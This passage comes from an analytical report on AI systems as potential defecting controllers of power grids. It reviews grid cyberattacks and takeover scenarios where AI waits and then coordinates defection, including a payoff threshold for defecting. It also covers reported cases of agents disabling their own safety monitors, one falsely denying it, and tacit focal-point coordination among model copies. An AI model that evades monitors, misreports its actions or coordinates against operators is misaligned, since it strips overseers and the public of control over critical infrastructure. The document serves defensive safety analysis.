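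Bouvier and colleagues blame how they measured the connections. Each bus has strong links to a few others, which makes γ and γ_N very large even though most pairs of buses have no direct link. Real grids are similarly sparse, so the theory may often be too pessimistic about them. The simulation is only mildly reassuring, because it covered one hostile generator in a simplified linear model. Even a bounded disturbance can be large enough to damage equipment or trip a relay.

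They also proved that several hostile parts can be treated mathematically as one larger one. The theory can therefore represent defection by a large set of parts, but the conditions become harder to meet as the hostile part grows.

Real power systems are non-linear. Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025) extended the work toward non-linear systems in *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority*, but instead of measuring Z, they estimate how much more control effort the system needs to reach a target on time when one actuator turns hostile. They define effort as the square of the control signals, added up over time, including the hostile actuator's signal.

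The effort cannot be calculated exactly for most non-linear systems, so Padmanabhan and Ornik approximate it from the average control signal. In a made-up example with two state variables and two actuators, their upper limit was reasonably close to the effort they calculated for a range of hostile inputs. They did not test a power grid. They also assume that the operator can observe the hostile input, possibly even in advance, which an embedded attacker would probably not allow.

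### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

Attackers caused blackouts in Ukraine by commanding breakers to open, a simpler method than any of these models describe. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), they spent months inside the utilities' office networks, collecting passwords and working their way to the control systems. On 23 December 2015, they took over the operators' workstations and opened breakers at about 30 substations.

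Kyivoblenergo, one of the companies, had seven substations at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts offline for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a technical report for the North American electricity industry. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, puts the number of customers who lost power in western Ukraine at nearly 225,000.

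The breakers worked normally, carrying out commands that came from the proper workstations, just as they would if an AI system with legitimate authority had sent them. The attackers then disabled the backup power supplies for two control centres to prevent a quick recovery. According to university lecture notes from LMU (2026), the attackers also wiped workstations, flooded call centres with fake calls and corrupted the converters that carried commands to equipment in the field.

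Staff switched to manual operation, drove to the substations and closed the breakers. Power returned within one to six hours, but the computer systems took months to recover fully, and CCDCOE reports that the grid continued to run under constraints. Power returned quickly because the breakers were undamaged and the attackers could not stop a person on site from closing them.

In December 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride used the communication protocols of grid equipment to send commands to a transmission substation's breakers, so the attackers no longer needed to operate a workstation by hand. Staff again restored power manually.

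The software also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, but a programming error kept it from working. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers expected staff to reconnect the substation by hand and wanted its equipment unprotected when they did. If Slowik is right, the attackers planned to use the manual recovery to cause physical damage.

### Poland, December 2025

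On 29 December 2025 in Poland, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers attacks on the points where the farms connect to the grid and analyses two wipers, programs that destroy data.

In *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, Paganini (2026) reports that the attack came during severe winter weather and affected communications but did not interrupt electricity or heat. He also reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's security service, the FSB.

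In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also reached a second heat and power plant that December. The attackers used a private APN, a mobile-network gateway reserved for one organisation's devices. A separate line is not enough to make a channel independent, because an attacker who finds a way onto the line can use it too. An organisation might reasonably have regarded a private APN as separate from the internet and therefore safe.

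The Polish attack resembles the start of Shelar and Amin's game, because an outsider reached many small generating sites on the same day. The reported damage was to the links between the sites and their operators. An attacker that took control of the generators' set-points could also have tried to lower the local voltage. The case shows that an outsider can reach dozens of sites, but not what would happen if their controllers were used against the grid.

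### Breakers and crews

A breaker can be a remedy, as in the four-source example, or the attackers' weapon, as in Ukraine, depending on who can command it. The most independent arrangement is a switch that a person can operate on site, with a way to disconnect remote control so that the attacker cannot reverse the change after the crew leaves.

Manual recovery takes much longer as the number of sites grows. Suppose a utility has ten crews and each needs an hour per site, including travel. They could visit 30 substations in three hours. If an AI system ran 3,000 batteries and solar installations, the same crews would need 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous work, provided they still had their manual skills.

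A utility can save time by disconnecting many nodes with one switch. Opening a breaker at the substation cuts off every battery and solar panel on a line, but also the customers and any uncompromised generators there. Separate breakers avoid this, but the utility must buy and maintain one for every node. Shelar and Amin's results suggest giving priority to clusters at the far ends of the lines, where a compromised node does the most harm to the voltage.

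Someone also has to decide which breakers to open. In Ukraine, the dispatchers and crews wanted to restore power. If an AI system does the dispatchers' work, the order to open a breaker may have to come from the same system that used the equipment to attack the grid.

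## From 2019: AI systems as operators who might defect

In the last stage of the three-stage interdiction model, an operator tries to keep the network running. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a society could lose that operator without any outsider breaking in. His account drops the models' assumption that the operator shares the defender's goals, though he was not writing about interdiction models and used no equations.

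### A failure too large to recover from

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its scores, but the scores don't show why it performs well. The system may be pursuing its developers' goals, or it may be seeking influence and performing well to get it. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default. He also saw a reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to fake it.

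Checking for good behaviour does not necessarily expose an AI system that seeks influence. If companies give more authority to systems that seem trustworthy, such a system does best by seeming trustworthy. Monitors can catch it only while they understand more than it does. Once people no longer do, the monitors have to be AI systems too, and those may also be seeking influence.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems begin by making themselves useful, though now and then one fails badly. If people become good at preventing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Meanwhile, society depends on more and more automation, until it could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. Passing that point changes the systems' incentives, because a system that misbehaved earlier would probably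 lose its position, but afterwards there may be nobody able to remove it.

He expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. A local shock causes a few systems to go wrong, which exposes other systems to conditions not covered by their training, so they go wrong too. Some may be seizing an opportunity while others are malfunctioning, and an engineer trying to restore power might not be able to tell which are which.

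The loss of control could also be quiet. Christiano imagined military leaders who issue an order, find that it has no effect, and then find that their response has no effect either. Similarly, a control-room dispatcher might order a battery to stop charging and, when it doesn't, order its breaker to open, but the same AI system handles both commands and carries out neither.

Suppose a different AI system controls each source in the four-source example. If only B's controller withholds its 40 megawatts, the reserve covers the loss and the utility replaces the controller. If C's controller also withholds its power, the town is 30 megawatts short. If all four withhold power together, the town loses all 100 megawatts and the operator has nothing left to respond with. A controller trying to do damage therefore has good reason to wait for the others.

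One critic later complained that Christiano's scenario did not specify whether AI systems would have to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became unrecoverable, or how closely they would need to cooperate. An interdiction model can fill part of this gap by calculating how much damage a particular set of defecting systems could do to a particular network, but it cannot predict whether those systems would defect together.

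### Would powerful AI systems police each other?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He expected them to police each other and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at the same time, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders would first need some way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

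Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, replied that a system might gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules, for example if it expected people to take back the influence they had given it. He also doubted that the systems would need much coordination. In China's warlord era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders seized power without a strong agreement to do so. Dai thought most leaders today refrain from coups because a coup would not get them anything they want more than the power they already have.

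A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows where the two disagree. Let V be the value to a controller of keeping its present position, W the value of a successful joint defection, and p the chance that enough others defect for it to succeed. A failed attempt is worth nothing. If a loyal controller always keeps its position, it does better by defecting when

> pW > V, or p > V/W.

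If W is 10 and V is 8, the controller would defect only if p, its chance of success, were above 80 per cent. In these terms, Ngo objects that influence makes V large and that p is small without coordination. Dai replies that V may be smaller than it looks. A controller that expects the utility to replace it soon might put V at 2, and would then defect if p were above 20 per cent.

The warlords suggest a further correction. A commander who stayed loyal while others seized power might lose his army anyway. If a loyal controller likewise loses its position whenever the others succeed, loyalty is worth only (1 − p)V, and the condition becomes

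> p > V/(V + W).

When V is 8 and W is 10, the threshold falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent. Each defection also raises p for the remaining controllers, so a few early defections could set off many more even if the controllers had no plan to defect together.

Ngo later narrowed the question to whether some group of systems could cause and benefit from a catastrophe while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. On a power grid, the difficulty would depend on how many nodes each system ran. Dividing the nodes among several companies' models would help only if those models did not tend to fail together, which the next section examines.

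### Waiting for a chance to win

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asked whether AI systems could win if they attacked people, leaving aside whether they would want to. He thought human-level ability would be enough because there could be so many copies, whereas earlier arguments had mostly relied on an AI system far more intelligent than any human. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent in number to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

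Karnofsky expected companies to spread these systems through the economy because it would be profitable. The systems would take part in corporate decisions and perhaps operate vehicles, robots and military drones. Even hostile systems would mostly behave well while their numbers and authority grew. A few would cause trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using AI. He compared them to a population before a revolution, when people avoid doomed attacks on the government by themselves and wait until they see a real chance of winning together.

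The systems in his scenario are vulnerable because people could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers are. He therefore thought the systems would first need to secure property of their own, perhaps through human allies, or to fake normal work on a company's machines. An AI system that attacked a power grid would have a similar problem, because a long blackout could shut down its own data centre once the backup generators ran out of fuel. It might therefore avoid the most damaging attack, which is the one an interdiction model is designed to find.

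Karnofsky also considered the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will balance each other. He answered that this balance does not protect people if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. But Ngo doubted that willingness, and Karnofsky did not try to establish it. His scenario openly assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that join together against them.

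Both scenarios are hard to test for in advance because a hostile controller that is waiting to act behaves like a loyal one. Years of good service are therefore only weak evidence of loyalty. It is easier to check whether AI systems have enough authority to do serious harm, which both scenarios require.

### How much authority AI has at the end of 2026

An AI system might advise a person who makes the decision, adjust a single device by itself, or direct many nodes at once.

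| Authority | Who changes the set-points | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A human operator | In use for forecasts, alarms and recommendations |
| Control of one device | The AI system | Small predictive models in some modern controllers |
| Control of a whole network | The AI system | A specialised agent on trial in one Chinese county; no general-purpose model |

Most AI in grid control rooms gives advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that give operators live information and recommendations to help them decide faster. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a US national laboratory's tool for handling alarms, which uses an AI model running on the control room's own premises. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the grid software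 company OATI, promotes AI as a way to condense large amounts of data for operators without replacing them. OATI has commercial reasons to offer that reassurance, but it matches the other accounts.

An adviser can still do harm. A tool that sorts alarms or summarises readings sits between the sensors and the operator, so it could have the same effect as the false telemetry described earlier. If A failed in the four-source example and the tool hid the failure, the reserve would again go unused, even though the tool controls none of the sources. The town's independent meter would reveal the shortage to the operator only if its reading bypassed the tool.

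The AI models that control equipment directly are mostly small and specialised, and utilities may acquire more of them without deliberately choosing to. According to CISA and its partners, some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They expect manufacturers to sell increasingly sophisticated devices whose AI can change how the equipment is controlled. The AI in one battery can do no more harm than that battery can, but if a manufacturer updates thousands of batteries from one place, all of them may run the same model.

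General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, do not yet have authority over whole power grids, and none of the operators, laboratories and vendors above reports giving them such authority. Human dispatchers and conventional software still run the grids. The closest cases are the Xinchang County pilot, which uses a specialised agent, and the language-model agents that have worked only on test networks.

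This could change. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that Marc Spieler, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, expects humans to remain in the loop "for now". It also reports concerns that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are supposed to prevent. Public information may also be incomplete, because utilities do not announce every use of AI.

### How advice can turn into authority

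AI companies have delegated far more of their own work to AI than utilities have. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its software. The share of research and development work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

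Human review has not kept pace. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, people review no more than about one in a million of all records. People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the process into delegating the work, then its review, and finally the decisions. At a utility, an AI system might first calculate set-points for a dispatcher to approve. Later, a second AI system might check the calculations, with the dispatcher looking only at those it flagged. Finally, the first system might send the set-points itself.

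The pressure to continue arises because a process can run only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose a dispatch decision takes eight minutes of analysis and two minutes of human approval. If AI makes the analysis almost instant, the total falls from ten minutes to two, and the only way to save more time is to shorten or remove the approval. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input.

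Utilities will probably automate more slowly than AI companies, because nobody can undo a blackout the way a programmer can usually undo a bad code change. Many utilities are also regulated local monopolies, so they worry less about a competitor automating first.

Authority can also shift without anyone deciding to transfer it. In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, distinguish nominal control, which the rules assign to a person, from the control that the person can exercise in practice. A dispatcher may trust an AI system's recommendations too readily. The system may pursue its stated objective in a way that nobody intended, or behave well in familiar conditions and pursue something else in unfamiliar ones. It may also act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

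The review found that many organisations would struggle to respond because they often lack staff who can examine an AI system, tools that list the data and software it depends on, and plans for incidents that involve it. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the first unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people need to confirm an alarm, find someone with the authority to act, and check that the action worked. In the four-source example, if A is out of service and battery D is charging against orders, the town loses 20 megawatt-hours for every hour that D's breaker stays closed. This loss continues while nobody knows who may disconnect the battery, even if a detector raises the alarm within a second.

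The evidence on these questions is thinner than the evidence on AI-assisted hacking. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 deal with new abilities to attack or defend, 40 with control authority and 35 with response capacity, with some sources counted more than once. These totals reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how often each problem occurs. Thapa and colleagues also excluded speculative risks with no concrete path to infrastructure, and the adversaries they consider are mostly people. The review gives good reasons to think that operators could lose effective control of an AI system, but very little evidence about whether a system would try to cause that.

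### What governments advise

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends several ways to limit what an AI system can do. One is to send data out of the control network for the AI system to analyse, without giving it lasting access to the network. The system could then mislead the staff but could not change a set-point.

Where AI does control equipment directly, the guidance warns that a problem can grow before operators notice it. It suggests using safety limits or separate sensors to trigger human intervention. Utilities should decide in advance how poor an AI system's performance must be before they return to conventional automation, and plan how to bypass or replace the system. They should also record its actions under an identity separate from those of staff and ordinary software, and negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features.

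These measures would restrain an embedded attacker only if it could not alter the limits, sensors or records. The guidance does not discuss that condition in much detail, because it deals mainly with errors and outside attacks. Its table of risks includes manipulated data, models that become less accurate over time, invented answers and staff who rely too heavily on AI, but not an AI system that deliberately works against its operator. An independent sensor is useful whether or not the AI system is acting deliberately, since it shows the operator what the equipment is doing.

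The guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners also note that most international technical standards for AI were written with office computing in mind and suit industrial control less well. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body, has proposed "bright-line criteria" for separating acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI in industrial control, and hopes to inform regulation. It would be easier to check compliance with a clear rule, such as a ban on letting an AI system control the breaker that disconnects it, than with a general duty to keep humans involved.

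### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents doing programming work inside the company weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). One agent was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program and removed its monitor so that the result would match the code it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

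ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to complete their tasks, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off. It is making its monitors harder to disable and developing tests for whether agents tend to evade them.

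The false denial is the most suspicious detail, because the task did not require it. The agent may have been hiding what it had done, or it may have described its work inaccurately, since language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements with no apparent purpose. Researchers could try to distinguish over-persistence from evasion by testing agents where disabling the monitor does not help them complete the task. If an agent disabled it anyway, over-persistence would be a less likely explanation.

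These cases are weak evidence about whether AI systems are waiting for a chance to attack. Karnofsky predicted scattered incidents before any large-scale defection, but careless systems with no hostile aims would cause them too. OpenAI could disclose only the cases it found, so an agent that skilfully evaded monitoring would not be among them. Neither of the two agents was running infrastructure. They ran on different models and worked on separate tasks, and the reports give no sign that they coordinated.

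Other incidents in 2026 were more aggressive. ABC News reports that OpenAI's models had earlier carried out a self-directed hack of another company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later found several similar incidents. Those agents had to break in, as an outside attacker would. The agents in the October cases did far less, but they are closer to an embedded attacker because they already had the access they needed to alter their monitors.

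Testing a controller before installing it may not reveal its aims either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary AI models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A utility therefore could not treat a good test result as proof of loyalty, although the finding does not show that the ordinary models are misaligned.

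An agent that removes a monitor by mistake leaves the operator as blind as one that does it on purpose. Intent matters more for predicting what happens next, because an agent that made a mistake has no reason to wait for a storm or for other controllers to join it. A utility can guard against both kinds of agent by running the monitor on equipment that the controller has no permission to change.

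## Whether AI systems would fail or defect together

The damage embedded attackers can do depends mostly on how many controllers defect at once. In the four-source example, losing one source leaves the town at most 10 megawatts short, while losing all four leaves it 100 megawatts short. Nobody has yet seen a group of AI controllers defect on a real grid, so any estimate of how many would defect together has to start from related cases. The oldest of these concern ordinary equipment.

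### Common-cause failure

An engineer who installs a backup pump is relying on the two pumps not to fail together. If each has a 0.001 chance of being out of order when needed, and the failures are independent, both are out of order one time in a million. But both may fail because they share a faulty part, a careless maintenance crew or a flooded basement, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

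The usual way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that hit every unit, and that the rest are independent. If p is the chance that one unit fails, the chance that two fail together is approximately

> βp + ((1 − β)p)².

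With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the chance that both units fail together is about one in 10,000, which is 100 times what independence predicts. Nearly all of it comes from the shared term, βp, so adding a third or fourth unit barely reduces it. If the same figures applied to the controllers of the town's four sources, all four would fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, compared with once in a trillion if they failed independently.

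The value of β is mostly a matter of judgement. One international safety standard uses a checklist of 37 questions, on topics such as physical separation and staff training, which gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. They also list features that let one cause affect several units, including shared design, software, procedures and staff. Copies of one AI model share at least the software, and two copies that receive the same input will usually go wrong in the same way, so 10 per cent is probably much too low for them.

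The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, so a planner can't use it to judge whether to expect three defecting controllers or ten.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on the answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

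Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two universities, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

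The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs from both universities shared faults. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification was clear on these points, but some parts of the problem were hard in ways that led several programmers to make the same mistakes.

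Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was fairly modest, since they had said that the result might not extend to other programs and that voting could still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared faults.

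Testing cannot establish the rate of very rare failures, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95 per cent confident that two controllers fail together less than once in a million trials, a utility would need about three million trials without a joint failure, and it could not run that many realistic emergencies.

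In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same error, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

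Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, largely by removing the errors of a few unusually bad programs, one of which had failed 10,469 times. Voting did little to prevent failures from the shared error, and many groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30 per cent. Using several models therefore helps, but a planner who assumes they fail independently will overestimate the benefit.

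### Errors that language models share

Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that progress may be making rival models more alike.

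Shared errors also make majority voting unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

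A correlation of 0 between two models' errors means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. If N estimates all have the same variance and each pair has correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

> N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. For small models making rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Between answers from the same model it was 0.91, which makes 30 answers worth 1.1.

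Correlations between models vary a lot with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged which of two answers was better, the correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

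*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared ten models on 62 tasks. Eight had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, which performed best, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. The same two brands had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study. A utility would therefore have to measure how independent two models are on work that resembles running a grid, rather than rely on a general figure.

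Even good measurements of how often pairs of systems fail together would not give the size of the largest joint failure. Suppose three controllers each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. These figures are consistent with all three never failing together, and also with all three failing together a quarter of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and looked for the effect in 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to pairs of language models predicted about 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may have wrong answer keys, which would also make every model appear wrong. If the effect is real, the worst case for a large group of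 AI controllers is more likely than their behaviour in pairs suggests.

### Mistakes, goals and timing

The fact that AI systems give the same wrong answer in an exam does not show that they would attack a power grid together. Systems can make the same mistake, share a goal or act at the same moment, and any one of these can happen without the others.

Suppose copies of one model control ten batteries. If they all misread an unusual frequency signal and start charging during a shortage, they make the same mistake while trying to help. If they all try to weaken the utility, but on different days, they share a goal, and an ordinary reserve can cover each loss in turn. If they all start charging at midnight because electricity is cheaper then, they may overload the local lines without any error or hostile aim.

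The measurements above are almost entirely about mistakes, but AI systems can also act at the same time for a quite different reason. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents manage the savings of millions of clients. Making the automated selling rules act at different times reduced the amount that everyone sold at once, but spreading the clients across several AI providers did not. Staggering automated actions would also help protect a grid against accidental surges, but it offers less protection against controllers that choose when to act.

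Controllers on one network also react to the results of each other's actions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that when similar trading agents act on the same market, each one's error changes what the others see next, so errors can build up. Feedback can also counteract shared behaviour. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents at first strongly favoured the same carriers, but whether this lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices and capacity responded to their choices. Either could happen on a grid. If charging batteries pull the frequency down, a controller that responds by discharging will correct the error, while one that disconnects to protect itself may make it worse.

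Shared goals are harder to study, because nobody can measure a model's goals directly. One approach is to ask whether the methods for giving AI systems good goals would fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. The paper illustrates why this matters with a developer who uses ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

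Three of the seven methods fit easily into the way companies now train models. One rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker system supervise the training of a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that these three share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if, for example, AI abilities jumped suddenly, a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or checking a model's work were as hard as doing it. Methods with fewer of these weaknesses tend to be expensive or untried. Six of the seven could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but generalised wrongly to new situations.

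Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument, and other researchers might fill in the table differently. But it makes it less reassuring that rival companies train their models separately. If they use the same few methods, a condition that defeats the training at one company could defeat it at the others.

The systems produced by such a failure would not necessarily have the same goal. One might aim to stay in service and another to raise its score on some internal measure. Even identical copies may have conflicting aims. If each of ten copies aims to keep its own battery in use, they have the same goal in one sense, but each might have no objection to the utility retiring the other nine.

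### How copies could coordinate without messages

Controllers that wanted to act together would need to choose the same moment. Sending messages would be risky, because the utility might read them. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can often coordinate without communicating. If pairs of strangers are offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, many people will say 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such obvious choices focal points.

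AI controllers could use a public event as a focal point for when to act. If a hundred controllers all saw the same national emergency on the same morning, they would not need to signal one another to act together. The crisis in Christiano's scenario would serve this purpose, because every controller could tell that the others were seeing it too.

To rely on this, a controller would have to believe that the other controllers want the same outcome, run enough of the network to succeed, have noticed the event, and see this event, rather than last month's storm, as the occasion to act. The others would have to believe the same about that controller. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that if one player finds the first of two options much more striking and the other finds the second more striking, the game may have no focal point.

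Copies of one model could defect together while knowing less. If two copies reason in the same way from the same information, they will usually reach the same decision, even if neither has considered the other. A copy that is inclined to act also has some evidence that the others are too. It would still need to know roughly how many copies there are and which nodes they run.

Models might also develop conventions through ordinary work. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that groups of interacting language models settle on shared conventions without anyone directing them.

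### Experiments on tacit coordination

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well models can match each other's choices without communicating. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter or a city. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner of their own kind, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's.

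| Instruction | Two people agree | Two copies of a model agree |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| Give a different answer | 4% | 27% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how a larger group would behave. If two random members agree 72 per cent of the time, then on average between 72 and 85 per cent of the group give the most common answer. (The lower limit is the agreement rate and the upper limit is its square root.) For people the range is 31 to 56 per cent. In the earlier example of ten equal batteries, six hostile ones were enough to overwhelm the rest, and 72 per cent of ten is about seven.

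The second row of the table also matters for a grid, because a utility often needs its controllers to do different things, such as charging at different times. Copies were bad at this even when they were trying to do it.

Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, but more often than people did. Agreement also fell when Ballestero and colleagues gave the models different personas or set them to answer more randomly. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. This suggests that copies agree mainly because they are similar, and only a little because they reason about each other.

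Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people often picked something with cultural meaning. Models from the same family coordinated better with each other. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes made coordination worse. One model wrote longer and longer justifications and then chose the first option on the list, which fails when the partner has the list in another order.

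These experiments show that the models can coordinate, but they don't test whether the models would use that ability against anyone. The researchers told the models to coordinate, named the game they were playing, and gave them a harmless question. A model that guessed wrong lost a point or a prize. An AI controller on a grid would have to recognize the game without being told, and it could lose its position if it guessed wrong.

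### Why joint defection is hard

Controllers on a real grid would rarely be as alike as copies in an experiment. Even if they run the same model, one may manage a battery and another a pumping station, with different instructions, different tools and months of different records. One may have read about the emergency while another has been monitoring its own temperature readings. The model that chose the first item on a shuffled list shows that even a small difference can be enough to make copies act differently. Models from rival developers differ further, though the studies of shared errors suggest that these added differences are smaller than one might expect.

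Defecting alone is also dangerous. With the values used in the previous section, a controller should defect only if the chance of success is above 44 per cent. Suppose again that there are ten equal batteries and success requires at least six of them. A controller that defects needs at least five of the other nine to defect too. If the others decide independently, its chances of success are as follows.

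| Chance that each of the others acts | Chance that at least five of the nine act |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% |
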